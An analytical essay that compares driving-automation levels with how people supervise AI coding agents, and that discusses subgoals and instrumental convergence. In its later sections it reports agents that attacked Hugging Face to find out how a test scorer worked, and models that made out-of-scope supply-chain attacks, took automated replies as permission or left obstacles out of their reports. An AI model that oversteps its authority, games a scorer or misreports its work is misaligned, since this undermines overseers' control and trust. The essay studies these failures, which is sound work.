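Features at both levels have only limited object and event detection and response (OEDR). A Level 1 feature, which controls either steering or speed, detects events only within that dimension of control, and even there it can't recognise or respond to some of them. Adaptive cruise control, for example, slows down for the car in front but doesn't steer round a pothole. The driver handles the rest of the OEDR and any motion control the feature doesn't perform, supervises the feature, and decides when to switch it on or off.

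In one example from SAE International, the driver of a car with a Level 2 parking feature stands outside it and holds down a button on the key while the car parks itself. The car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches for hazards. If a dog runs into the car's path, the driver releases the button and the car stops. With a Level 1 parking feature, the car steers into the space and the driver works the pedals.

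A driver who supervises has to watch for the feature's mistakes (clause 3.27), while a receptive person only has to respond to an alert or an evident failure (clause 3.22). Suppose the glass falls out of a side mirror while a Level 3 system is driving. SAE International doesn't expect the person in the driver's seat to notice, because the loss isn't obvious and doesn't affect how the system drives.

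Receptivity isn't enough at Level 2, because the feature can make some mistakes without alerting the driver. If a camera fails, a Level 1 steering feature displays a malfunction message and switches off. But SAE International doesn't count a momentary lapse as a system failure if it results from the feature's design limits (clause 3.17). A feature that can't recognise a certain kind of roadworks may steer towards the cones without warning, even when every component is working normally.

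### Three agent products

Code completion suggests the next few lines while a programmer types. Other products run the full agent loop but stop for a person's approval before each edit or command. A third kind works alone and submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone usually reviews before it becomes part of the shared code.

| Function | Code completion | Agent that asks before each action | Agent that works alone and submits a result |
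|---|---|---|---|
| Planning the steps | Programmer | Agent | Agent |
| Acting | Programmer, using some suggested lines | Agent, after approval | Agent |
| Monitoring outside events | Programmer | Agent and person | Agent |
| Checking the work | Programmer | Agent and person, one action at a time | Agent, then a reviewer |
| Accepting the result | Programmer | Person | Reviewer |

All three products could use the same language model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* similarly argues that developers can choose an agent's level of autonomy instead of treating it as an inevitable result of greater capability.

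Code completion would be Level 0, since it isn't sustained. An agent that asks before acting looks more like a Level 2 feature, since a person has to catch its bad actions. But a Level 2 car turns the wheel without waiting for permission, so the driver has to react to something the car is already doing, while an engineer can study a command for ten minutes before approving it.

An agent that works alone resembles a Level 3 or 4 system while it runs, but a reviewer then inspects the result and can reject it. Driving has no equivalent, because nobody can undo a finished drive.

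### Combinations without a driving level

J3016's levels are cumulative. Leaving aside the ODD, they depend on motion control, OEDR and fallback. A system can control neither steering nor speed, one of them, or both. It either performs complete OEDR or does not, and the same is true of fallback. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, of which the standard uses five.

Most other combinations of automated functions would be of little use in a car. A system that detected every hazard but controlled nothing could only warn the driver, and SAE International leaves warning systems out of its classification. The software equivalent, an AI reviewer that comments on code a person has written, is an ordinary product.

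An agent could also plan the payments upgrade for an engineer to carry out, or the engineer could write the tests and have the agent write code to pass them. If each of the five functions in the table goes entirely to a person or entirely to an agent, there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations, not counting those with shared functions. A scale for agents couldn't rank all of these in one order. For example, an agent that only edits and an agent that only reviews each take over one function, but the engineer still has to review in the first case and edit in the second.

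### Why watching is hard

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why the work automation leaves to people can be harder than the work it removes. Designers often automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable, then expect the same operators to watch the automation and take over when it fails.

Bainbridge cited N. H. Mackworth's 1950 laboratory studies of vigilance as evidence that even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention for more than about half an hour on something where very little happens. She concluded that people can't effectively monitor for rare faults, so an automatic alarm has to do it. Then someone has to notice if the alarm breaks. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

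Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without practice. An operator who was once experienced may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Operators also need to know the current state of the plant. Those who ran a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but someone who takes over in an emergency doesn't have that time. Something has usually gone wrong by then, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

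Bainbridge also doubted that people could check a computer's decisions as it made them. The computer may consider more factors than a person can, and do it much faster, so the operator can judge only whether the decisions seem acceptable. If the designers used a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough, it's unclear on what basis the operator should overrule it. This part of her argument applies fully to an engineer who has to watch an agent work at its own speed, but less to one whose agent waits for approval, because she can take as long as she needs to read an edit.

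She also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. An agent might similarly resend failed payments until they go through, so that nobody notices the payment service getting worse. She advised that automatic systems "should fail obviously".

The paper draws on other people's research, mostly in process plants and aircraft, and reports no experiment. A driver on a motorway also has more to look at than an operator watching a steady control panel. But Strauch (2017), in *Ironies of Automation*, a review that borrows her title, found the problems still unresolved. He had retired from the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents in the US.

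### Drivers in Level 2 cars

For *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation*, Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) filmed 30 drivers on their commutes for six to eight weeks. None had used Level 2 automation before. Once a week the researchers told them to drive without it, to compare the same people on the same commute with and without automation.

On the interstate, the drivers used automation more than 70% of the time. They tended to drive manually when conditions were demanding, so they seem to have chosen sensibly when to use the feature. The videos showed no significant increase in fatigue or fidgeting with automation. Earlier simulator studies had found more fatigue, but Cooper and colleagues point out that simulators often prevent the ordinary things drivers do to stay alert.

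However, the cars issued more warnings as the weeks went by. These warnings often mean that a driver has looked away from the road or isn't applying enough force to the steering wheel. The increase suggests that the drivers supervised less closely as they got used to the system, though some may have learned to treat the warning as a reminder.

The study's findings on fatigue are reassuring, but an alert driver can still be distracted by a phone. The study had only 30 drivers, so it could also have missed a small effect. The cameras facing the drivers may have made them more careful.

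Interviews with Tesla users in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* suggest that some people stop supervising altogether. Users of standard Autopilot described becoming complacent over time, working on a laptop or, in one case, going 44 miles without looking up. The interviews didn't show the same complacency with FSD Beta, a test version of a more ambitious system. If FSD Beta made more mistakes, this would fit Bainbridge's view that people stop watching automation that has worked well for a long time. But interviews can't establish the reason for the difference or how common the complacency is. The paper also cites an on-road study by Stapel and colleagues that found no substantial difference in attention between manual and partially automated driving.

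### Approving an agent's commands

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people supervised Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, the agent asked for approval before each action by default.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user approved all actions automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
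| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn is the time from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change of strategy, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. They are therefore more like Level 2 drivers than new users are, because they watch actions in progress instead of approving them beforehand.

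The figures don't show whether experienced users supervise well. A higher interruption rate may mean that they notice more mistakes, but it doesn't measure how many they miss. Only about a third of all interruptions supplied corrections or missing technical context, and another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

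Anthropic also looked at individual tool calls by agents that its customers had built. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. By contrast, the drivers in Cooper and colleagues' study took control when the road was demanding. One explanation is that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, so people supervise complex tasks less closely even if those tasks need it more.

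Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that directly measured missed errors. A research firm recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The experiment compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode, in which a separate classifier checks each tool call and blocks risky ones. The table is calculated from Anthropic's totals.

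| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode caught 89.0%. Together they would have caught 943, or 89.6%, so the testers would have added very little to auto mode.

The testers also got worse during a session, rejecting about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this kind of decline approval fatigue. But fatigue can't explain why testers failed to reject about 83% of the commands early on. Some may not have understood the command, or may not have cared about a system that wasn't theirs. Shorter sessions or more breaks would therefore solve only a small part of the problem.

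Anthropic was testing its own product, which it made the default for new sessions on several plans in August 2026. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing to lose, so an engineer in charge of a live shop would probably do better. Real users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this doesn't prove that they are careless, because most prompts are probably for harmless commands.

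Auto mode also changes the person's role. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval, so the user mainly has to be receptive to those requests. But the classifier let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and it doesn't alert the user to commands it allows. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems. In J3016's terms, the division of roles depends on the operational design domain (ODD), and the same agent could have a higher level of automation on a copy of the shop than on the shop itself.

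### Reviewing finished work

A pull request reviewer sees the result rather than each command. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of review at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, by which time AI had written about 90% of the pull requests.

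Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average rose from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. AI accounted for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools, adjusted for company-wide changes, and their main estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. Developers chose when to adopt the tools, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

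The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a written comment by a person | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentage of pull requests with a written comment fell, but the number rose, so the totals don't support the conclusion that reviewers became lazy. If the number of pull requests rises from 100 to 310, the number with a written comment rises from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rises from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

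Reviewers didn't single out AI's work for neglect, either. He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month, and found that those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those with such signs, but the gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also studied open-source projects, and found that most pull requests that a person made with AI closed without an explicit review.

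It's hard to tell whether less human review did any harm at the company. Developers didn't later reverse a larger share of changes, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But a change can contain a security hole for months before anyone has a reason to reverse it, and He and colleagues had no data on defects or incidents. The company also paid for unlimited AI tools and had many new code repositories, so other companies may not see the same gains.

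The operators Bainbridge described watched a panel on which almost nothing happened, while these reviewers had more to read than they could manage. An alarm can help the operators, but the reviewers also need someone to decide which changes a person has to read.

### Giving people a function or a watching role

One response to this evidence is to avoid partial automation. If people can't supervise reliably, their supervision provides little protection. On this view, a company should either have engineers do the work or wait until an agent can do it safely without supervision. Bainbridge took a similar position on failures that develop within seconds. She wrote that nobody should build a process if such a failure would be unacceptable and automatic systems can't reliably protect against it.

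The approval experiment is good evidence for this view for long series of prompts. The driver studies are weaker evidence, since Cooper and colleagues' drivers stayed alert and chose sensibly when to use automation. Waiting for a higher level of automation would not solve the whole problem. A Level 3 user doesn't have to watch, but still has to take over with little recent practice and only a few seconds to understand the situation.

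Another view is that partial automation can work if the person keeps a whole function instead of a watching role. Level 1 offers some support for this, since a driver using adaptive cruise control still has to steer and therefore has to look at the road. SAE International says that field experience has shown no significant misuse of Level 1 features, and that systems for monitoring the user are mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3. A possible reason is Bainbridge's observation that manual operators notice abnormal changes in whatever they look at as part of their control task.

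Claude Code's users also seem to pay more attention when they have a real decision to make. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. But a user may reject a plan over taste, and unsuitable plans are probably more common than dangerous commands. The difference shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more of the errors in them.

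Keeping a function has limits too. Bainbridge added that manual operators may be just as poor at noticing changes in things they don't control. An engineer who writes the tests for the payments upgrade will probably notice a broken refund, but she may not notice that the agent has copied customers' card numbers into a log file. Some functions are also hard to separate, as when a pilot controls pitch by hand while an automatic system controls the throttle. And dividing the work differently changes it, as the substitution objection predicts, so the engineer may find her own function harder once the agent performs the others.

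The second view seems the better guide for most agent work, because the evidence against partial automation mainly shows problems with asking people to watch or approve a stream of small actions. But none of these studies compares the two arrangements directly. A fair test could repeat the approval experiment but have half the testers plan the work or write the tests themselves, then count the errors each group missed.

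Suppose the agent working on the payments upgrade asks for approval 300 times and the engineer spends ten seconds on each request. That takes 50 minutes, and by the end she may be approving almost everything. She could instead spend that time on three decisions: the order of the changes, the lost payment method and whether to release. An automatic check would review the individual commands, but it would miss some dangerous ones, so the agent should work on a copy of the shop until she approves the release.

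## Subgoals and the line between planning and goal-setting

A subgoal is an intermediate result the agent pursues to reach the goal the company gave it. During the payments upgrade, the agent adopts many subgoals that nobody listed in advance. Most are harmless, such as finding a function's new name, but others change what the company will get or give the agent access it didn't have before. If an engineer has kept three decisions for herself, the agent can end up making one of those decisions without her noticing.

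### How programs produce subgoals

In the late 1950s Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote the General Problem Solver, a program for puzzles and proofs in logic that also served as a theory of how people solve problems. It worked mainly by means–end analysis:

1. Compare the current state with the goal and pick out a difference.
2. Find an action that usually reduces that kind of difference.
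3. If the action is possible now, carry it out and start again.
4. If it isn't, adopt the missing conditions as a subgoal and apply the same method to them.

Their everyday example is a parent who wants to take a child to nursery school. The difference is distance, which a car can reduce, but the car needs a new battery. A repair shop has batteries, but its staff don't know that the parent needs one, so the parent has to find a phone and call them. A subgoal can therefore look nothing like the goal it serves, and an observer who sees only the phone call can't tell what it is for.

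Users of the General Problem Solver supplied its list of possible actions and a table matching each action to the differences it reduced. The program could choose only from that list, so its plan could include taking a neighbour's car only if somebody had listed that action.

A language model has no such table. It writes each next step based on patterns learned in training, which included many descriptions of how people do similar jobs. The result often looks like means–end analysis. For example, when the refund test fails, the model may write that it first needs to find the function's new name. But the agent loop does not force it to follow this method, so it may also write a step that brings the goal no closer. Sometimes it issues a tool call without stating a subgoal, and an observer has to infer one. Subgoals are easier to identify when there is a separate planner, because it has to pass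 them to the executor in writing.

The agent's actions are also much harder to list, because a command line and a web browser let it do thousands of things that nobody at the company has thought about. The General Problem Solver was limited by its list of actions, but the agent's limits have to come from its permissions, its training and the wording of the request.

### Why requests leave ends open

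The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that people's plans are normally partial. Someone who decides in March to spend a week in Lisbon in June hasn't yet chosen a flight or a hotel. Deciding everything at once would take too long, and many of the decisions would be wasted because circumstances change. The traveller fills in the plan over time, and has to choose each means early enough for it to work.

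Earlier decisions limit later ones. A hotel in Porto is no use to someone who has decided on Lisbon, and a flight on the day of a sister's wedding conflicts with the plan to attend it. Bratman called this a "filter of admissibility", meaning that existing plans rule out some options before the person compares them.

The company's request is incomplete in the same way. Someone has to choose the means, such as which file to edit first, and someone has to specify the end, such as what counts as interrupting sales. The philosopher David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that much practical thinking is about what would count as reaching an end, and that people often consider the means later.

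A longer request would help but wouldn't remove the problem, because each new condition contains terms that somebody has to interpret. If the company allowed no more than 1% of payments to fail, the agent would still need to know over what period to measure this, and whether to count payments that fail because customers mistype their card number.

Bratman was describing people who fill in their own plans and so usually know what else they intend to do. An agent that fills in someone else's plan may not know that person's other intentions. Suppose the finance director intends to negotiate lower fees next month with the firm that processes the shop's card payments. An engineer might have heard about this over lunch, but the agent won't have the information unless someone wrote it down. The agent can therefore choose a subgoal that is consistent with everything it has read but conflicts with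 the company's plans.

Goal-setting can't include every decision that the request leaves open, since that would cover almost everything the agent does. But not every step that serves the request is planning, because people can serve a request in ways that the person who made it would never accept.

### Four subgoals, four tests

During the payments upgrade, the agent might adopt any of these subgoals:

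- Write a missing test. Nothing checks gift-card refunds, so the agent writes a test for them.
- Postpone the deadline. Tests are still failing on Thursday, so the agent schedules the release for Monday.
- Obtain production credentials. "Production" is engineers' word for the live system. The new version needs a change to the live database, and the agent has no password for it.
- Replace the payment provider. A rival provider's library would fit the shop's code with less work, so the agent opens an account there and moves the payments across.

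Four questions help to sort subgoals into planning and goal-setting. Would the company regard the subgoal as one way of doing what it asked? Does the subgoal need authority that the company hasn't granted? Does it affect people outside the task? Does it outlast the task?

| Subgoal | One way of doing what the company asked? | Needs authority not granted? | Affects people outside the task? | Outlasts the task? |
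|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write a missing test | Yes | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Postpone the deadline | No | Yes | Depends on the reason for Friday | Usually not |
| Obtain production credentials | Probably | Yes | Possibly | Yes, until someone cancels them |
| Replace the payment provider | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the duration test counts against writing the missing software test. The new test will stay in the code after Friday, and the company's engineers will have to maintain it. But the job itself is meant to make a lasting change, since the upgraded library will stay in the code too. Lasting effects are more worrying when the company doesn't know about them, as with a copied password or a program that the agent left running.

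Postponing the deadline gives almost the reverse result. Friday was part of the request, so releasing on Monday doesn't fulfill it, yet the delay is over by Tuesday. The agent can postpone the release just by continuing to work, without a password or special tool, so a harness that checks tool permissions won't detect that the agent exceeded its authority. How much this matters depends on why the company chose Friday. If the supplier switches off the old version on Saturday, customers won't be able to pay, but if a manager just wanted to finish before the weekend, perhaps nobody will mind.

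An agent can also miss a deadline without setting a new goal. One that aims for Friday and finishes on Monday has failed to meet the goal, while one that decides on Wednesday that Friday doesn't matter has changed it. The release date is the same in both cases, but the company can tell them apart more easily if the agent warns it as soon as a delay looks likely. An early warning also lets the company drop a feature or bring in another engineer.

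The request and authority tests differ most clearly in their results for the production credentials. The company wants the release and would accept that someone has to change the database. But it may have withheld the password on purpose, since the same password might open every customer's payment records. The agent can resolve the conflict by asking the engineer for access, which it already has the authority to do. Using a password found in an old file would serve the same goal, but finding the password doesn't give the agent permission to use it.

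The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a real case of this kind. It instructed agents to attack a set of simulated networks and retrieve a hidden "flag", and gave them internet access to download tools. OpenAI says the agents were authorised to attack only the specified networks, and lists 19 events, two of which involved its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents were still pursuing the goal AISI had set, but by means they weren't authorised to use. According to IT Brief UK, AISI attributed such behaviour to an agent's persistent pursuit of its assigned objective.

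AISI's definition of cheating combines the same two conditions. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), it covers any out-of-scope or explicitly prohibited action that a model takes to achieve the task's goal. Every model AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations attempted to cheat at least some of the time.

All four tests count against replacing the payment provider, but the result of the request test depends on how the request is described. If the company asked for a library upgrade, a new provider is a different project. If its underlying aim was to keep payments working, a new provider looks more like a means. Almost any action can count as a means if the request is described generally enough, while a very narrow description would make even choosing between two versions of the library a new goal.

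The best remedy is to start from the company's original request and ask what the company would say beforehand if it knew the side effects. Its relief afterwards that the new provider works is weaker evidence, because the result might have been luck. The answer is still a prediction, and people in the company may disagree. The sales manager might welcome a provider that accepts more cards, while the finance director might object to losing her negotiating position.

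Only the request test directly separates planning from goal-setting. The authority test is about permission, which even a good plan may lack. The other two tests help estimate how much harm a mistake could do. It makes sense for an agent to go ahead if a subgoal clearly fits the request and the agent has the authority, and to ask if either is in doubt. It should ask at a lower level of doubt when a subgoal affects customers or will last for years.

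### Subgoals that serve almost any goal

Some subgoals are useful for so many goals that limiting an agent's goal does little to prevent them. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems would tend to protect themselves, preserve their goals, improve themselves and acquire resources, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a similar list in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and called the idea the instrumental convergence thesis. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues for the sake of something else.

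The argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. The agent has a goal and chooses actions according to how much it expects them to help.
2. Some intermediate results, such as more money, computing power or access, would help with almost any goal in a wide range of situations.
3. The agent can recognise this and has some way to obtain them.
4. The benefit to the goal outweighs the cost, and nothing else in the agent's goals or training rules these results out.
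5. Therefore, agents with very different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate results.

A modest goal doesn't prevent this. Suppose a failed upgrade would cost the company £10,000, and the agent has a 90% chance of success with its current test machine. Renting ten more machines for £200 raises the chance to 97%, which is worth 0.07 × £10,000 = £700. Renting another ninety for £1,800 raises it to 98%, which is worth only another £100. An agent that takes the cost into account stops after ten, while one that considers only the chance of success rents all hundred and would keep renting as long as the chance rose at all.

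Bostrom made a related point in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A machine told to make a million paperclips can never be completely certain that it has counted them correctly, so it always has some use for more resources to check the count.

Cars have such subgoals too, since a full tank helps with almost any trip. But the tank has a fixed capacity, and a car can do little except drive. A passenger who fixes the destination therefore limits the car's behaviour quite tightly, even if the car reroutes on the way. Fixing the goal limits a software agent much less, because a password or a rented machine could help with this upgrade and with hundreds of other jobs.

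One objection is that language-model agents may not pursue goals as the first premise requires. Learning from human writing and further training doesn't necessarily produce a system that always looks for the action most likely to succeed. Kirgis and colleagues' two research agents, for example, left more than half their budget unspent, which is hard to reconcile with a general drive to acquire resources. But developers regard giving up early as a fault and train models to be more persistent, so this objection may weaken over time.

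Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about future technology, offered another reply in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expected AI to consist largely of services that perform bounded tasks with limited time and resources. A system that has to finish by Friday usually gains little from a plan whose benefits arrive next year. This is a good reason to doubt that the agent would try to build up a fortune, but it gives little reason to doubt that the agent would take the database password, which is useful immediately and may take no effort to get.

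Mathematical work supports only part of the second premise. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in a class of simplified decision problems, the best strategy for most goals keeps more options open. The result is about ideal strategies for a very wide range of goals, and trained systems may not follow ideal strategies or have goals that vary so widely. In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow considered agents with randomly selected desires. He found that they would be biased towards preserving their desires and towards choices that leave more choices later, but found no such bias towards several other items on Bostrom's list, including acquiring resources.

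Designers can also try to make the fourth premise false by training an agent to stay within its permissions even when this makes success less likely. Omohundro's claim allows for this. The training works only to the extent that the agent recognises the limits of its permissions, and a company usually leaves many of those limits unstated when it makes a request.

Given these objections, the thesis is a poor guide to what a particular agent will do in the near term. But a fixed goal still isn't enough to keep an agent's subgoals within bounds, because overstepping a limit is sometimes the easiest way to finish an ordinary job.

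### From a passing score to Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cyber skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

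The agents seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. Many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete in the required way, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. They believed a scorer would read the record of their work and reject improper solutions, and they hoped to find clues about the scorer at Hugging Face. As with the parent's phone call to the repair shop, each subgoal makes sense only as a means to the one before it.

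The agents attacked another company to solve a problem that didn't exist, since OpenAI wasn't using a scorer that read those records. Clearer limits might not have stopped them, because their instructions already allowed only one approach, and Wijk and colleagues found that the agents recognised the attack as out of scope.

This is good evidence that an agent can keep its assigned goal and still adopt subgoals that its principal would reject. It is weaker evidence for instrumental convergence. The agents sought wider access, which would have helped with many tasks, but they all had the same kind of goal, so the incident can't show that different goals lead to the same subgoals. Some agents also risked failing their own task to gain information for the others, which would be surprising if each cared only about its own score. They had a general inclination to help their peers, and may have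 taken messages from other agents as instructions.

The incident also doesn't show how often agents do this in ordinary work. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets couldn't be attacked in the required way, and OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once. The investigators also had to leave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, so the account of the agents' motives may be too charitable.

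### Opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

On 28 September 2026, AISI published results from a simulated test of GPT-6 Astra that it had run before the model's release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an unrequested attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Astra still occasionally completed such attacks when AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only certain local systems were in scope.

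Astra often asked for permission and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. The two older models never asked. Asking is the right response to a doubtful subgoal, but it gives little protection if the model treats a vague answer as approval. In the payments upgrade, the engineer would have to make sure that an out-of-office reply couldn't give the agent access to the database password.

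OpenAI's own tests rank the two newer models in the opposite order, and OpenAI describes Astra as stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) gives the figures for a test, modelled on the Hugging Face incident, that set the models difficult or impossible tasks. OpenAI also simulated tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports the number of serious flags across 54,218 of these simulated tasks.

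| What the testers counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| AISI: runs with a completed out-of-scope attack | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: cases that went beyond the authorised scope, on difficult or impossible tasks | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: serious flags in simulated internal coding tasks | 73 | 34 |

These results are compatible because the tests put the models in different situations, but they show that an agent has no single rate of staying in scope. Astra's 34 flags amount to about one in 1,600 tasks, far below AISI's 29.2%, so a company that asks for a routine upgrade should expect a rate closer to Astra's. Still, one of Astra's flagged cases involved extracting a service's credential and using it to read workplace messages. Socket adds that Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials, although it had fewer flags overall.

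AISI's figure also reflects both willingness and skill, since a more capable model will finish more of the attacks it starts. Skill can't explain the whole difference, because AISI found that Astra engaged in a range of unsanctioned activity at a higher rate than the older models. The models may also have behaved differently because they noticed signs of a simulation. AISI had turned off the safeguards against cyber attacks, which would likely have blocked much of the behaviour, according to *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). The safeguards would have stopped the actions, but the model might still have adopted the same subgoals.

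### Persistence and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it in late September after internal tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model could continue a task without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools or services even when doing so could be unsafe.

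The same model had become better at finishing its work, and that improvement may be closely related to the fault. In means–end analysis, an obstacle produces a new subgoal. An agent trained to get past obstacles therefore often has to decide whether to do things like look for another password when one is refused, a decision it would never face if it gave up at the first refusal. Jain said it remains difficult to keep an agent within its scope while letting it push through obstacles.

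Neither report gives a rate, so we can't tell how often GPT-6.1 Astra overstepped or how much worse it was than GPT-6 Astra. The model was also less reliable in describing what it had done, which was a second reason for the decision. The reports are consistent with a model that went beyond its authorised scope by pursuing the user's goal too persistently, without setting itself a new goal.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. In the payments upgrade, the engineer might then read that the database change succeeded without learning that the database had first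 refused the agent access, so she would have no reason to ask how the agent got in.

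## Whether a scale for agents should leave out goal-setting

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it went too far in pursuing goals that its users had set. Other agents choose what to work on in the first place. J3016 offers little help in classifying them, because it treats the destination as the user's choice and leaves it out of the levels. The case for leaving goals out of a scale for agents as well can be put as three premises and a conclusion:

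1. A scale of automation should record who performs the assigned work.
2. Goals belong to the principal, so setting them is not part of the assigned work.
3. A scale that mixes the two hides who is responsible for a bad result.
4. Therefore, the scale should leave goal-setting out.

To test this, suppose the web shop also runs a maintenance agent, with a standing instruction to keep the shop's software secure and up to date. Each morning it looks through the code and the suppliers' announcements and decides what to work on. One Monday it decides to upgrade the payments library. From then on it does the same work as the agent that the company asked to do the upgrade.

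### Testing the premises

The premise about assigned work has a good practical basis. A company buying an agent wants to know how much attention it will need, which depends on who plans, acts, watches for events and checks. A designer can also change who does each of these while keeping the goal fixed. Feng, McDonald and Zhang's framework, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes one example agent at five levels of autonomy. The model, tools, surroundings and user's request are the same at every level, and only the user's role changes.

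Their example shows that the goal can be separated from the work, but not that the goal is unimportant. The word "assigned" implies that somebody assigned the work, and nobody assigned the upgrade to the maintenance agent. If "assigned work" means whatever task the agent is doing now, the scale can classify the upgrade but leaves out the decision to start it.

The premise about goals could mean either that the company has the right to set the goal, which few people would dispute, or that the company actually sets it. A scale of who does what needs the second claim, which is true of the payments agent but false of the maintenance agent. If the company indirectly chose the upgrade by writing the standing instruction, then it also indirectly chose every edit. The same difficulty arises in J3016 with taxi fleets whose software picks the destinations.

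*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) quotes another international standard, ISO/IEC 22989 on AI terminology, which defines an autonomous system as "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. A Level 5 car that takes its owner anywhere she asks would not be autonomous in this sense, because she sets the goal. The paper's preferred definition is based on the capability to perform long sequences of actions in complex environments without needing supervision or correction. The payments agent could meet that definition without choosing its tasks.

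The premise about responsibility is partly right. Suppose a scale gave an agent one point each for planning, acting, monitoring, checking and choosing its tasks. An agent could score four by doing everything except choosing its tasks, or by choosing them and leaving the checking to an engineer. If an unwanted upgrade broke the shop, the score wouldn't show whether a person had asked for the upgrade.

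That is a good reason not to add the two together, but a scale that omits goals doesn't show who asked for the upgrade either. The conclusion that the scale should leave out goal-setting follows only if there is nowhere else to record who chose the task. The argument therefore supports keeping goal-setting separate from the level, but not leaving it out altogether.

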